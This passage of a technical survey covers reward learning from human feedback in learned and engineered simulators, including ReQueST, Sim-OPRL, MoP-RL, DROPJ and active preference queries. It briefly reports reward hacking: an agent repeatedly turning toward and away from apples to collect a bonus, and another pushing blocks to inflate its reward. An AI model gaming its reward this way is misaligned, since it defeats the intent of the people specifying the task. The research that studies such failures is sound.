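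This is good evidence that labels on hypothetical states can teach a reward model about a danger the agent has never met, though it is not evidence that a learned simulator will contain that danger. Reddy and colleagues wrote this task's movement rule by hand, and each query was a single jump from the starting point to any position on the map. The simulated user was in effect labelling points on the map, and ReQueST could pick a point inside the trap as easily as any other.

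Car Racing was closer to a real application. The simulator was a neural network fitted to recorded driving, and the agent had to steer from images, covering as much new road as possible while keeping off the grass. ReQueST's score peaked near 1,700 on Leike and Reddy's chart, while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. Reddy and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a lack of variety in the comparison methods' clips, which rarely showed the car leaving the road. As a result, the reward models trained on those clips could not distinguish good driving from bad.

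Part of the benefit came from searching for queries. When Reddy and colleagues instead drew random clips from the same simulators, learning took more labels in the digit and navigation tasks, and the final score in Car Racing was much lower. When the test environment matched the training environment in the digit and navigation tasks, ReQueST did about as well as the comparison methods or worse, because real trajectories already covered the situations that mattered.

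### Which settings worked best

The best value of $\lambda$ was different for each task.

| Task | Simulator | Best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Image generator fitted to all ten digits | An intermediate value |
| Navigation | Movement rule written by hand | 0 |
| Car Racing | Neural network fitted to recorded driving | ∞ |

Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation task as a check in which $\lambda = 0$ should succeed and $\lambda = \infty$ should fail, and they tried no other values. The agent's top speed was 0.01 of the square's width per step, so a realistic one-step query could not reach the trap. In Car Racing, by contrast, adjusting the states freely produced clips that made no sense to a viewer, even with a high $\lambda$, so the researchers had to start each clip from a real frame and restrict the search in other ways.

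They conclude that queries should be further from the data when deployment will differ more from training. This is reasonable, but designers often don't know how different deployment will be. It may also matter that navigation had the simplest simulator, since any point on a map is a query people can understand, while an image generator pushed far from its data tends to produce a blur.

The four acquisition functions also varied in usefulness. Dropping the disagreement queries hurt performance on the digits and in navigation, where the networks estimated their uncertainty well. In Car Racing, the reward-minimising queries mattered most because they showed the car leaving the road as quickly as possible, which supplied the unsafe examples that the data lacked. Novelty queries helped at first on the digits but later wasted labels, because a person would see little difference between the images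 that scored as novel.

Collecting the recordings can still be unsafe. Reddy and colleagues gathered their data by random exploration, and they acknowledge that this may enter unsafe states. Random actions are harmless in a video game, but a robot steering at random along a pavement could hit somebody before the first query was ready. They propose careful demonstrations and records of past failures as alternatives, although they didn't test either.

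### A 3D arena and human labellers

Leike and Reddy called for tests in 3D worlds with more realistic physics and other agents. Rahtz and colleagues used a 3D world, though without other agents, and replaced both the random exploration and the simulated user with people.

The agent saw first-person images of 96 by 72 pixels and had about 15 seconds (900 steps) to eat three apples by walking up to them. Two apples lay in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. One version of the arena had the open edge described earlier, and the other had two red blocks that the agent was not supposed to touch. The distance between these blocks set the reward that a conventional learning agent received, so an agent that pushed them apart could give itself a high reward without eating anything. Each version came in three sizes, and in the smaller arenas the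 hazards were closer to the agent's route.

Twenty contractors recorded about 15,000 trajectories for the simulator, working eight hours each. Rahtz and colleagues asked them to explore instead of just collecting apples. The contractors had to visit every part of the arena, look at things from different angles and vary how they moved, without falling off or touching the blocks. The simulator, a network with 50 million parameters, learned to predict up to 150 steps ahead so that long clips would stay coherent. Training it took about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

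Labelling took only 10 person-hours, so building the simulator accounted for 94% of the human time. In the first round, one contractor spent eight hours on 500 clips in which the agent acted at random. In the second, a contractor spent two hours on 200 clips, of which half maximised the reward predicted by the first reward model and half minimised it. The search for these clips adjusted only the actions, as in ReQueST's $\lambda = \infty$ variant, and the simulator determined their consequences.

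### Drawing a reward curve

The contractors drew reward sketches instead of choosing among three labels. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) introduced this technique in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, where they used it to label recordings of a real robot arm. A person moves the cursor along a video and draws a curve whose height shows how well the task is going at each moment. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way. The technique works when people can reliably compare two moments of the same video, as when a robot is stacking blocks. Cabi and colleagues note that it is less suited to tasks such as walking, because the movement repeats and no moment is clearly further along than another.

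They also found that people agreed about which moments of a video were better but used different overall scales, so their reward model learned mainly from comparisons between frames of the same video. Rahtz and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce the heights of the curves directly, so differences in scale mattered more. They tried to standardise the scale, which ran from −10 to 10 on the contractors' screens, through their instructions. Contractors were to draw 0 with no apple in view and 2.5 for a distant apple, rising to 10 for one within reach. They were to drop the curve straight to −10 as soon as the agent came too close to an edge or a red block. If a clip was too blurred to follow, they were to draw 0, so a dangerous event that the simulator rendered badly could be labelled neutral.

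If sketches are based on the distance to an apple, the best policy is to walk up to an apple and stand there. Rahtz and colleagues fixed this with a hand-written bonus of 100 points, which the agent earned whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 (on a scale from −1 to 1) and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. This happens when the agent eats an apple and the apple disappears, but also when the agent walks up to an apple and turns sharply away. The agent sometimes turned away, looked back and turned away again to earn the bonus repeatedly. This loophole came from the researchers' bonus rule, not from people's labels.

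### Fewer accidents and fewer apples

In the arena with the open edge, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than training the conventional agent. Contractors caused all of the remaining events by mistake while recording. The agent trained without acting in the arena, so more careful contractors could have brought the number close to zero. Leaving the contractors' accidents out of the data did not significantly change the agent's safety.

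The trade-off was a less capable agent. In the version with an edge, ReQueST's agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the conventional agent, which learned from the true reward, ate all three. An agent acting at random ate one and fell off in about half of its test episodes. In the version with red blocks, ReQueST's agent did better than the conventional agent, which learned to push the blocks and hardly did the task. ReQueST's agent took its rewards from the sketches, so it gained nothing by pushing the blocks. It still touched them more often than it had fallen off the edge, particularly in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

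The accident count leaves out the risk involved in choosing the reward model's settings. Rahtz and colleagues found that a reward model's error on held-out sketches did not reliably predict how well the agent would do. They had hoped to check finished agents inside the simulator, but it was not accurate enough over a whole episode. Instead, they ran agents in the "real" arena and chose the settings that did best, which they acknowledge nobody could do with a real robot. The comparison with the conventional agent is still fair because that agent had the same advantage, but the method does not yet remove the need for real trials.

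It was also slow. In each round of planning, the agent simulated 128 random action sequences of 100 steps, picked the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out its first 50 steps and planned again. A 15-second episode took about 15 minutes, even with 50 machines running the simulations in parallel. The agent also couldn't respond to anything new during those 50 steps, which last most of a second. That does no harm in an arena where only a gate moves, but it would matter near a pedestrian, who can take a step in that time.

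### Labels, data and the quality of the picture

The three labels of the original ReQueST failed in the 3D arena. Rahtz and colleagues repeated the procedure with "good" for eating an apple, "unsafe" for being near a hazard and "neutral" for everything else, and the resulting agent could barely eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost no examples of the goal to learn from. In Car Racing, good states are common because a car on the road keeps reaching new patches. Sketches solved the problem by rewarding the agent for approaching an apple as well as eating it. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that sparse labels also made the search for queries harder, because most small changes to a clip's actions would leave its predicted reward the same.

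Rahtz and colleagues collected 700 sketches, but performance levelled off after about 250, so more would not have helped much. The simulator continued to benefit from more data. In a separate test, they fitted simulators to between roughly 1,000 and 100,000 trajectories of random actions, and prediction error fell as a power law in the amount of data. They found no threshold below which the method suddenly stopped working.

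The simulator fitted to all 100,000 trajectories still had visible faults. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. These faults made the clips harder to label and the plans less reliable, and Rahtz and colleagues attributed most of the reward model's mistakes to them. Since extra data now helped little, they concluded that the network's design was probably the bottleneck.

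### What later work has changed

Simulators have improved a great deal since then. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) used a video-generation model to look for robot behaviour that would break physical or common-sense safety rules. The team validated the simulator against more than 1,600 real-world trials of eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot. In November 2026, Google gave paying subscribers access to a model that generates interactive worlds with sound (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Image quality is no longer the main obstacle. A simulator can still produce a convincing picture of something that would not happen, so for safety, comparison with real trials matters more than how good the picture looks.

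*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) applies a two-part objective like ReQueST's to video simulators. These simulators turn random noise into a clip, so different noise gives a different future for the same robot actions. An ordinary sample may show a bag of coffee beans landing safely when it could also have spilled. StressDream adjusts the noise to maximise the sum of two scores. The first is a vision-language model's estimate of whether the clip shows a named event, such as a spill or a collision. The second rewards noise that is statistically similar to the noise used in training, which keeps the clip plausible. In tests on driving and robot manipulation, this raised the share of possible failures that the simulator revealed from 54% to 94%.

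StressDream improves on planning with average predictions because it searches for the bad outcome among several possible ones, but somebody has to name the danger first. ReQueST's reward-maximising queries can reveal a danger nobody has thought of, as long as the reward model rates it highly and a person recognises it when they see it. StressDream also has no person in the loop, so it can find a collision but can't show how people would weigh it against a late delivery.

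Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, still rely on human feedback, but they ask people only which of two simulated trajectories they prefer, because they consider labelling every state in a clip a heavy burden. Their simulator is fitted to data from real exploration, which in some experiments is done by a policy that earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so the danger in collecting the data remains. Searching for good queries can also be slow. When Kazantzidis and colleagues reran ReQueST on Car Racing with a real person, that person had to wait more than three minutes for each 50-step clip.

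## Choosing which hypothetical behaviour to show

ReQueST is slow because it builds each clip by numerical search, adjusting the actions a little at a time. Two later methods replace this search with a policy or a person acting in the simulator. Sim-OPRL, by Pace and colleagues, uses a policy that might be the best one. DROPJ, by Kazantzidis and colleagues, uses a person at a keyboard who is allowed to crash. The two methods produce different clips, so people correct different mistakes.

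### Rolling out policies that might be best

Like ReQueST, Sim-OPRL starts from unlabelled recordings. It asks people to compare pairs of simulated trajectories and aims to find a good policy with as few comparisons as possible. A comparison helps with that only if the answer could change which policy the machine ends up using, which isn't always true of OPRL's queries about recorded pairs.

Before asking anything, Sim-OPRL trains five simulators, each on a different random sample of the recordings. Where they disagree about what follows an action, the recordings contain little evidence about it. The largest disagreement, scaled by the highest possible reward, gives an uncertainty score $u_T$. Sim-OPRL also keeps five reward models, and then repeats four steps:

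1. For each reward model, train the policy that scores best in the simulator, subtracting a penalty for actions with uncertain consequences.
2. Run each of these candidate policies ten times in the simulator.
3. Among runs by different candidates, find the pair on which the reward models disagree most about what a person would prefer.
4. Ask a person to compare that pair, and retrain the reward models on all the answers so far.

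The candidate for reward model $\hat R_i$ is

$$\pi_i = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb E_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[\hat R_i(\tau) - \lambda_T \, u_T(\tau)\big]$$

where the trajectories $\tau$ come from the simulator and the user chooses the weight $\lambda_T$. The disagreement about a pair is the largest gap between any two models' predictions:

$$u_P(\tau^1, \tau^2) = \max_{i,j} \big| P_i(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) - P_j(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) \big|$$

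Pace and colleagues describe Sim-OPRL's choice of behaviour as optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about transitions. A policy becomes a candidate if even one plausible reward model ranks it first, but relying on events that the simulators cannot predict does not improve its ranking. After the last question, Sim-OPRL trains a final policy with penalties for both kinds of uncertainty, so the reward uncertainty that favoured showing a behaviour to a person now counts against carrying it out.

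Suppose two reward models fit the labels on the pavement robot's recorded passes equally well. One predicts $10 - g$ all the way to contact. The other follows the same line down to 1 m and then drops to −100. The best policy under the straight line touches the pedestrian, and the best under the other model passes at 1 m, so Sim-OPRL shows a clip of each. The straight line implies a 73% chance that a person prefers the clip with contact, and the other model implies a chance of practically zero. People prefer the 1 m pass, and a few such answers discredit the straight line. OPRL could never tell the two models apart, because they agree about every recorded pass. If a third model places the drop at 0.5 m, its candidate passes at 0.5 m, and people can say whether they mind a pass that close.

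The penalty on uncertain transitions can prevent all this. No recording shows a pass closer than 1 m, so the five simulators may disagree about what a pedestrian does when the robot comes closer. If the penalty is more than 1 point per metre, every candidate stays at 1 m and nobody sees a collision. The same penalty applies to the final policy, so it stays at 1 m too. That is safe while the pedestrian keeps still, but the reward model has learned nothing about closer passes. ReQueST's reward-minimising queries, by contrast, are meant to show people dangers whether or not a good policy would go near them.

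Comparisons are also worse than ReQueST's labels at catching a mistake that all the reward models share. If all five gave the highest reward to touching the pedestrian, both clips would show the robot doing so, and a person who can only pick the better clip could not report that both are terrible.

### Why the reward-coverage term disappears

In Pace and colleagues' bound for OPRL, the reward term includes the coverage coefficient $C_R$, which is large or infinite when the recordings lack what the best policy does. Their Theorem 6.1 gives the corresponding bound for Sim-OPRL. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

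$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \epsilon_T + 2\kappa \sqrt{\frac{c_R}{N_p} \log \frac{\mathcal N_R}{\delta}}$$

The transition term $\epsilon_T$ and the other symbols are defined as before. The reward term no longer contains $C_R$ or the factor $\alpha$ for how OPRL chooses its pairs.

The proof for OPRL has to bound the reward model's error on the best policy's trajectories, although the labels describe recorded trajectories. The factor $C_R$ converts error on the recorded trajectories into a bound on error on the best policy's trajectories. The proof for Sim-OPRL first puts all the error from replacing the world with the simulator into $\epsilon_T$. It then only has to bound the learned reward's error on one policy, $\pi_{\text{sim}}$, which would be best in the pessimistic simulator under the true reward.

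If the true reward is among the surviving reward models, $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ is one of the candidates. Sim-OPRL has people compare the two candidates on which the surviving models' predictions differ most, so those predictions can't differ more on $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ than on the pairs people are labelling. As people label more pairs, the differences on those pairs shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_p}$, and the error on $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ falls with them.

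Coverage still matters, because $\epsilon_T$ contains the other coefficient, $C_T$. If no recording shows what follows one of the best policy's actions, the simulator must predict the outcome without data on it, and extra labels cannot correct the prediction. Simulator errors also increase the number of comparisons needed to guarantee a shortfall of at most $\epsilon$, which grows in proportion to $1/(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2$. For a target shortfall of 20 points, a simulator whose errors account for 15 points needs four times as many comparisons as one whose errors account for 10. If the errors account for all 20, the bound gives no guarantee, however many comparisons are collected.

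The theorem applies to an idealised algorithm. It assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, and its proof treats the labelled pairs as independent samples even though each query depends on earlier answers. The working version replaces the full set of plausible rewards with five neural networks, which may all be wrong in the same way.

### Sepsis and four smaller tests

The most realistic test was a simulation of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each of 20 steps, the policy decides whether to give antibiotics, blood pressure medication and mechanical ventilation. The state records heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen, blood glucose and whether the patient has diabetes. The reward is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. The recordings were 10,000 courses of treatment under a near-optimal policy with some random actions mixed in.

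Pace and colleagues tested Sim-OPRL against OPRL and PbOP, an algorithm that chooses queries in a similar way but runs its candidates in the true environment. They counted the comparisons each algorithm needed to come within 20 points of the best possible score of 100.

| Task | OPRL, choosing by uncertainty | Sim-OPRL | PbOP, acting in the true environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
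| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis | 642 | 225 | 75 |

PbOP needed a third as many comparisons as Sim-OPRL on sepsis. Every run adds to its data, so its simulator improves along with its reward model. But PbOP adds a bonus for actions with uncertain consequences, whereas Sim-OPRL subtracts a penalty. In a hospital, that bonus would mean trying unfamiliar treatments on patients to find out what they do. Avoiding this seems well worth another 150 questions, provided the simulator is good enough.

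Sim-OPRL has a large advantage over OPRL only in the first and last rows. In the other three tasks, it saved about a quarter of the comparisons. The five-state problem shows when simulated queries help most. All the recorded trajectories pass through a state with a negative reward, so that state appears on both sides of every recorded comparison and its effect largely cancels out. The simulator can join pieces of different recordings into a trajectory that avoids the bad state, and a single comparison then isolates that state's effect.

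With a budget of 30 comparisons, the two methods' scores on the running robot were close. Sim-OPRL beat uncertainty-based OPRL by 49 to 47 with recordings of random movement, by 69 to 63 with moderately skilled recordings, and by 80 to 72 with a mix of moderately skilled and expert recordings. The confidence intervals overlap in all three cases. Part of the gain may come from asking about good policies, which does not require a simulator. OPRIDE, from Yang and colleagues, also saves queries and uses only recorded pairs.

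Pace and colleagues used the five-state problem to test which parts of Sim-OPRL matter. Performance dropped when they removed the penalties from the final policy. It also dropped when they removed the transition penalty from the candidates, because people then gave feedback on regions where the simulator was unreliable anyway. Performance was also worse when they showed people any two candidates instead of the two in greatest dispute.

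Sim-OPRL needed more comparisons when the dataset was small or the recorded behaviour was poor. Perfect behaviour was an exception, because if every recording shows the same ideal sequence of actions, the simulator and the reward model have nothing to compare it with.

In these experiments, a program answered every query using the true reward. No clinician took part, so 225 is the number of comparisons the algorithm needs from someone who judges by the same reward formula the researchers use for scoring.

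### Reusing the planner's discarded attempts

MoP-RL, from Liu and colleagues, takes its clips from the planner that controls the agent. The planner simulates a batch of random action sequences, keeps the highest-scoring few, draws a new batch that resembles those, and repeats. Early batches contain clumsy behaviour, while later ones come close to what the reward model rates highest. MoP-RL saves trajectories from every batch, and people compare the pairs expected to reveal most about the reward. Generating the clips takes almost no extra computation because the planner has to simulate them anyway. If the planner can exploit a fault in the reward model, the fault should appear in the later batches, where a person can correct it.

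Between queries, the agent acts in its environment guided by a half-trained reward model, which is a drawback for safety. Liu and colleagues' method, MoP-RL, reduces the number of these training runs. In a small maze, using 60 comparisons, MoP-RL reached the goal in all 16 tests after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE, a method without a simulator, needed 200. When given two imperfect demonstrations, MoP-RL needed 18. It learned from them by adding random actions to a copy of the demonstrator's policy inside the simulator and assuming that more noise meant worse behaviour.

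These counts leave out the runs used to build the simulator. MoP-RL collected 1,000 of them by random exploration, compared with 150 for PEBBLE's initial exploration. With these included, MoP-RL's total was about three times PEBBLE's. Liu and colleagues reply that one simulator can serve many users with different preferences. The labels in their experiments came from a program that made no mistakes and skipped close comparisons.

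### A person drives inside the simulator

In DROPJ, Kazantzidis and colleagues let a person drive in the learned simulator and cut the clips from the result, instead of generating queries automatically. They do this because a person can often think of an instructive accident faster than an algorithm can find one.

They tested it on Car Racing, the video game used in ReQueST's experiments. The game stands in for the real world, and the simulator is a neural network fitted to 600 recorded drives. As in ReQueST, the simulator works on compressed frames and decodes its predictions into pictures. It carries a memory from step to step and samples each next frame from a range of possible ones. The researchers call the simulator a dream world and the drives inside it dream trajectories.

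The person watches the decoded pictures and steers with the arrow keys, as in the game. They explore, drive well for a while, and leave the road on purpose. Ten drives of about 30 seconds each were enough for Car Racing. DROPJ then cuts the drives into 20-step clips and draws random pairs for comparison. When the reward model is ready, the agent plans in the simulator using model predictive control and acts in the game. In each planning round, it considers 15 action sequences, such as driving straight, braking, or turning and then straightening out. It follows the best one for four steps.

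This technique removes nearly all the waiting. Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST with a real person, and its best model needed 75 clips. At 3 minutes and 14 seconds of computing per clip, the person would have waited about 242 minutes in addition to 102 minutes of labelling. Faster hardware would shorten that wait. With DROPJ, the person spent 5 minutes driving and 66 minutes answering questions. Both totals exclude the recorded drives, which would take about five hours at the same pace, and the ten hours spent training the simulator.

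To test whether the clips were better as well as quicker, the researchers kept ReQueST's labels of good, unsafe and neutral but took the clips from a person's driving. Average return (the total game reward per drive) was higher at every number of labels, but the difference between the best models was only weakly significant ($p = 0.06$), and time spent on the grass did not differ. Switching from labels to preferences improved the return much more clearly, and after 20 minutes of feedback every version that used preferences was ahead.

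### Giving a reason for a preference

Preferences alone did little for safety in these tests. DROPJ adds safety justifications, which record whether a person rejected a clip because it was unsafe. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues had already worked on learning from justified preferences in *How to Train Your Agent* (2022), but there people judged single actions while the agent was running, and their answers trained the policy directly. In DROPJ, people judge clips afterwards and their answers train a reward model.

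In DROPJ, the person first says whether each clip is safe, then says which is better only if both are safe. These answers determine a label $\mu$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means full preference for the first clip. The label also depends on two weights, $w_s$ for preferences based on safety and $w_{\text{def}}$ for preferences based on anything else, such as speed.

| First clip safe? | Second clip safe? | Better clip | Label $\mu$ | With $w_s = 1$, $w_{\text{def}} = 0.75$ |
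|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | not asked | $w_s$ | 1 |
| No | Yes | not asked | $1 - w_s$ | 0 |
| No | No | not asked | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | first | $w_{\text{def}}$ | 0.75 |
| Yes | Yes | second | $1 - w_{\text{def}}$ | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | equal | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The reward model trains on these labels with the usual cross-entropy loss. If $P$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip, the loss for one pair is

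$$-\mu \log P - (1 - \mu) \log (1 - P)$$

which is lowest when $P = \mu$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that happens when the first clip's total reward leads the second's by $\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$.

Suppose the car barely moves in the first clip and takes a bend neatly in the second. Both are safe and the second is better, so the label is 0.25. Training raises the second clip's reward until it leads by $\ln 3$, about 1.1 points, beyond which a larger lead would raise the loss. An ordinary preference would have given a label of 0, and a larger lead would always lower the loss. If the car had touched the grass on the bend, the label would have been 1 in favour of the car that barely moved, again with no limit on the lead. The default weight of 0.75 therefore limits how much the reward model can learn to value speed from any one pair, but the safety weight of 1 sets no such limit on the value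 of safety.

### Slower driving, but off the grass

*Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, the conference version of the DROPJ paper by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, reports results from 500 comparisons. The plain-preference version that allowed ties had an average return of 2,423 and spent 6.3% of its steps on the grass or kerb. Adding justifications, with weights of 1 and 0.75, cut time on the grass to zero but lowered the return to 2,097. The car now slowed down for bends, which it had previously taken at speed, sometimes running wide or spinning. The questions about safety raised the average time per comparison only from 7.4 to 7.9 seconds.

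A conventional reinforcement learning agent with access to the game's true reward averaged about 2,800, but it spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. The game's reward penalises grass only lightly, so it favours cutting corners. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest using plain preferences for an actual race and justifications for driving in a city centre.

Both differences between the two versions were statistically significant ($p = 0.006$ for return and $p = 0.02$ for grass). But the tests compared ten drives by the best model of each kind, so they mainly measure variation between tracks. They provide much less evidence about whether another person's answers, or another training run, would give the same result. One person supplied most of the feedback, although a second labeller's answers to the DROPJ queries produced a similar return and again no time on the grass.

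### Does the theorem guarantee safety?

Kazantzidis and colleagues also offer a theorem that reward models learned with safety justifications "prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives" when $w_s > w_{\text{def}} > 0.5$. Their proof uses the gradient of the loss, which determines how strongly each pair affects the reward model. For a prediction $P$ and a label $\mu$, that strength is $|P - \mu|$. When the model is undecided, with $P = 0.5$, the strength is 0.5 for a safety label of 1 and 0.25 for a speed label of 0.75. They conclude that safety counts for more in training and that the finished reward model will put it first.

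The calculation is correct for an undecided prediction on a single pair, but it doesn't support the conclusion about the finished model. The pull changes as predictions move away from 0.5, and the total depends on how many pairs of each kind people label. If a cautious driver produced 490 pairs of safe clips and 10 with an accident, the speed labels could easily dominate. The proof also leaves out the planner, which adds up predicted rewards over many steps and may reach states that no clip showed. A few points of extra speed could then outweigh briefly driving onto the grass.

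The conference paper's own experiments include counterexamples. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained models with 16 combinations of weights, using the same number of comparisons for each. The first row below is equivalent to plain preferences, and the other rows show every combination that satisfies the theorem's condition.

| $w_{\text{def}}$ | $w_s$ | Average return | Steps on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
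| 1 | 1 | 2,423 | 6.3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2,034 | 1.1% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1,986 | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 1,332 | 11.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1,272 | 13.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1,082 | 21.4% |

With a safety weight of 1, every combination beat plain preferences on safety. With a lower safety weight, all three were worse, even though safety labels still counted for more than speed labels. This may be partly because a lower weight caps a safe clip's lead. A weight of 0.9, for example, limits the lead to 2.2 points, however bad the accident in the other clip. The experiments therefore support giving safety labels full weight and discounting the rest, which is a useful finding but narrower than the theorem.

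The labels also don't distinguish minor accidents from serious ones. If both clips are unsafe, $\mu$ is 0.5, even if one shows two wheels on the kerb and the other shows a car deep in the grass. A person who considered both the verge and the cyclist unsafe would teach the pavement robot that they were equally bad.

### Ranking several dangers

Kazantzidis and colleagues address this with a version that allows several justifications, each with its own weight. The person names the most serious danger in either clip and says which clip is better, and the weight for that danger sets the label. A person could then name the cyclist as the danger and prefer the clip with the verge, so the robot would learn the difference.

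They tested it in a harder game, Obstacle Car Racing, with potholes that slow the car and other cars it can hit. The simulator needed 800 recorded drives and 42 hours of training, and the person drove in it for about half an hour. Faults in the simulated pictures forced the person to skip more pairs. The number of comparisons rose to 1,000 with potholes alone and 1,500 with both hazards. At about nine seconds each, 1,500 comparisons come to nearly four hours.

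With potholes alone, discounting other reasons to 0.75 reduced time on the grass and the share of potholes hit. It also raised the return, because a car that avoids potholes loses less time. Small changes in the weights shifted the balance between dangers. Lowering the pothole weight to 0.95 kept the car almost entirely on the road but made it hit more potholes, while lowering the grass weight to 0.95 did the reverse. The ceiling on the lead would explain why such small changes matter, since lowering a weight from 1 to 0.95 introduces a ceiling of 2.9 points.

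With other cars on the road, discounting was no longer a clear improvement. The agent hit fewer cars but more potholes, and it spent more time on the grass. Kazantzidis and colleagues explain that people had been marking down clips with near-unsafe states, in which the car was heading for an obstacle but hadn't hit anything by the end. Because these clips contained no collision, the warnings counted as ordinary preferences, and the discount weakened them.

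The dangers also affected one another. When the researchers lowered the weight for hitting cars, the agent also hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them. Designers therefore can't set such weights one at a time. They have to try combinations and see what the agent does, which again means testing a policy that may be unsafe.

### Accidents that nobody thinks to stage

A person at the keyboard shows the reward model the accidents they can imagine. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that human driving produced more varied clips than ReQueST's search (average diversity scores of 25.6 and 14.4). But a map of the states in both sets showed a few regions that only ReQueST had reached. The researchers think these were probably rare situations that the agent doesn't need to prioritise. This is reasonable for a racing game, but the rare situations on a pavement may include the dangerous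 ones.

DROPJ also collects all its feedback before the agent has a policy, so nobody sees what the planner does with the finished reward model until it acts. In the early experiments on learning from preferences, collecting all the feedback at the start led to reward exploitation. DROPJ may have avoided this partly because its planner chose among only 15 sensible action sequences, so it had few chances to find errors in the reward model. A stronger planner would search more widely and could find behaviour that the driver never tried.

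Sim-OPRL and ReQueST are better able to catch such behaviour, because their queries show people behaviour that the current reward model favours. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest training on a person's driving first, then running a few rounds of ReQueST's search to cover what the driver missed. They did not test this combination, but it would need far fewer of the three-minute waits than ReQueST alone.

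## Labelling behaviour in engineered simulators

A learned simulator is least reliable where recordings are scarce, and few recordings show accidents. For some machines, engineers can avoid this problem by writing the simulator themselves. They know how a wheeled robot brakes and turns, so they don't need recordings of collisions to calculate when it would hit somebody.

A crash in an engineered simulator wastes only computing time, so a policy can crash thousands of times while it learns. Engineers can also replay a scene with only one thing changed. A person could watch the pavement robot swerve onto the verge in one clip and towards the cyclist in another, with everyone else moving identically in both. Engineers can make a cyclist appear at the wrong moment instead of waiting for it to happen. However, somebody has to specify everything that matters, including how pedestrians and cyclists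 react.

### Composing a driving question from scratch

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues used a simulator of this kind to learn how people want a car to drive. They asked people for comparisons rather than demonstrations because people can demonstrate only how they drive, which may not be how they want to be driven. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), explains the method in full.

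The reward for a trajectory $\tau$ is a weighted sum of features that the engineers choose:

$$R(\tau) = w \cdot \Phi(\tau)$$

Sadigh used five features for the road's edges, the lane, speed, heading and closeness to another car. $\Phi(\tau)$ contains the sum of each feature over the trajectory, and $w$ contains the weights. Five weights are much easier to learn than a neural network, but if people care about something the features leave out, their answers can't add it to the reward.

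Each question fixes a scenario, meaning the starting positions and everything the other car does. It then shows two ways of driving through that scenario, $\tau^A$ and $\tau^B$. Write $d = \Phi(\tau^A) - \Phi(\tau^B)$ for the difference in features, and let the answer $I$ be $+1$ if the person prefers A and $-1$ if they prefer B. The probability of an answer follows the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(I \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-I \, w \cdot d}}$$

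At the start, all weight vectors of length 1 or less are equally likely. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every $w$ by the probability it gave to that answer:

$$p(w \mid I) \propto p(w) \, P(I \mid w)$$

For the pavement robot's choice between the verge and the cyclist, suppose the two features are seconds spent on the verge and seconds spent in the cyclist's path. Two candidate rewards are equally likely. The cyclist is the greater danger under the first, which has weights $(-0.2, -0.8)$, and the verge is under the second, which has weights $(-0.8, -0.2)$. Clip A shows two seconds on the verge and clip B shows two seconds in the cyclist's path, so $d = (2, -2)$.

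Under the first candidate, $w \cdot d = 1.2$, and a person prefers the verge with probability 77%. Under the second, $w \cdot d = -1.2$, and that probability is 23%. If the person prefers the verge, the two products are $0.5 \times 0.77 = 0.385$ and $0.5 \times 0.23 = 0.115$. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the first candidate a probability of 77%. A second, independent answer in favour of the verge would raise it to 92%.

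### Which pair to show

Before rescaling, each answer reduces the total probability of the candidates, and Sadigh calls the amount lost the volume removed. The method looks for the pair that removes the most volume even if the person gives the less informative answer:

$$\max_{d} \; \min\big\{ \mathbb E_w[1 - f_d(w)], \; \mathbb E_w[1 - f_{-d}(w)] \big\}$$

Here $f_d(w)$ is the probability that a person with weights $w$ prefers clip A, and $f_{-d}(w)$ is the probability of preferring clip B. The search covers only differences $d$ that two drivable trajectories could produce. It adjusts the scenario and both trajectories by gradient ascent, much as ReQueST adjusts its clips, but the known dynamics prevent the car from teleporting.

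The first expectation is the predicted chance that the person picks B, so the rule favours pairs whose answer is hard to predict. Taken literally, it also favours pairs of identical clips, because nobody can predict which one the person will pick. Sadigh's working version replaces $f_d(w)$ with $\min(1, e^{w \cdot d})$ to make the computation faster, and this also fixes the flaw. The table applies both versions to the pavement robot's two candidates.

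| Pair of clips | Chance of preferring the first, if the cyclist matters more | Chance if the verge matters more | Score, exact formula | Score, working formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verge or cyclist | 77% | 23% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Avoiding both or endangering both | 88% | 88% | 0.12 | 0 |
| Two identical clips | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

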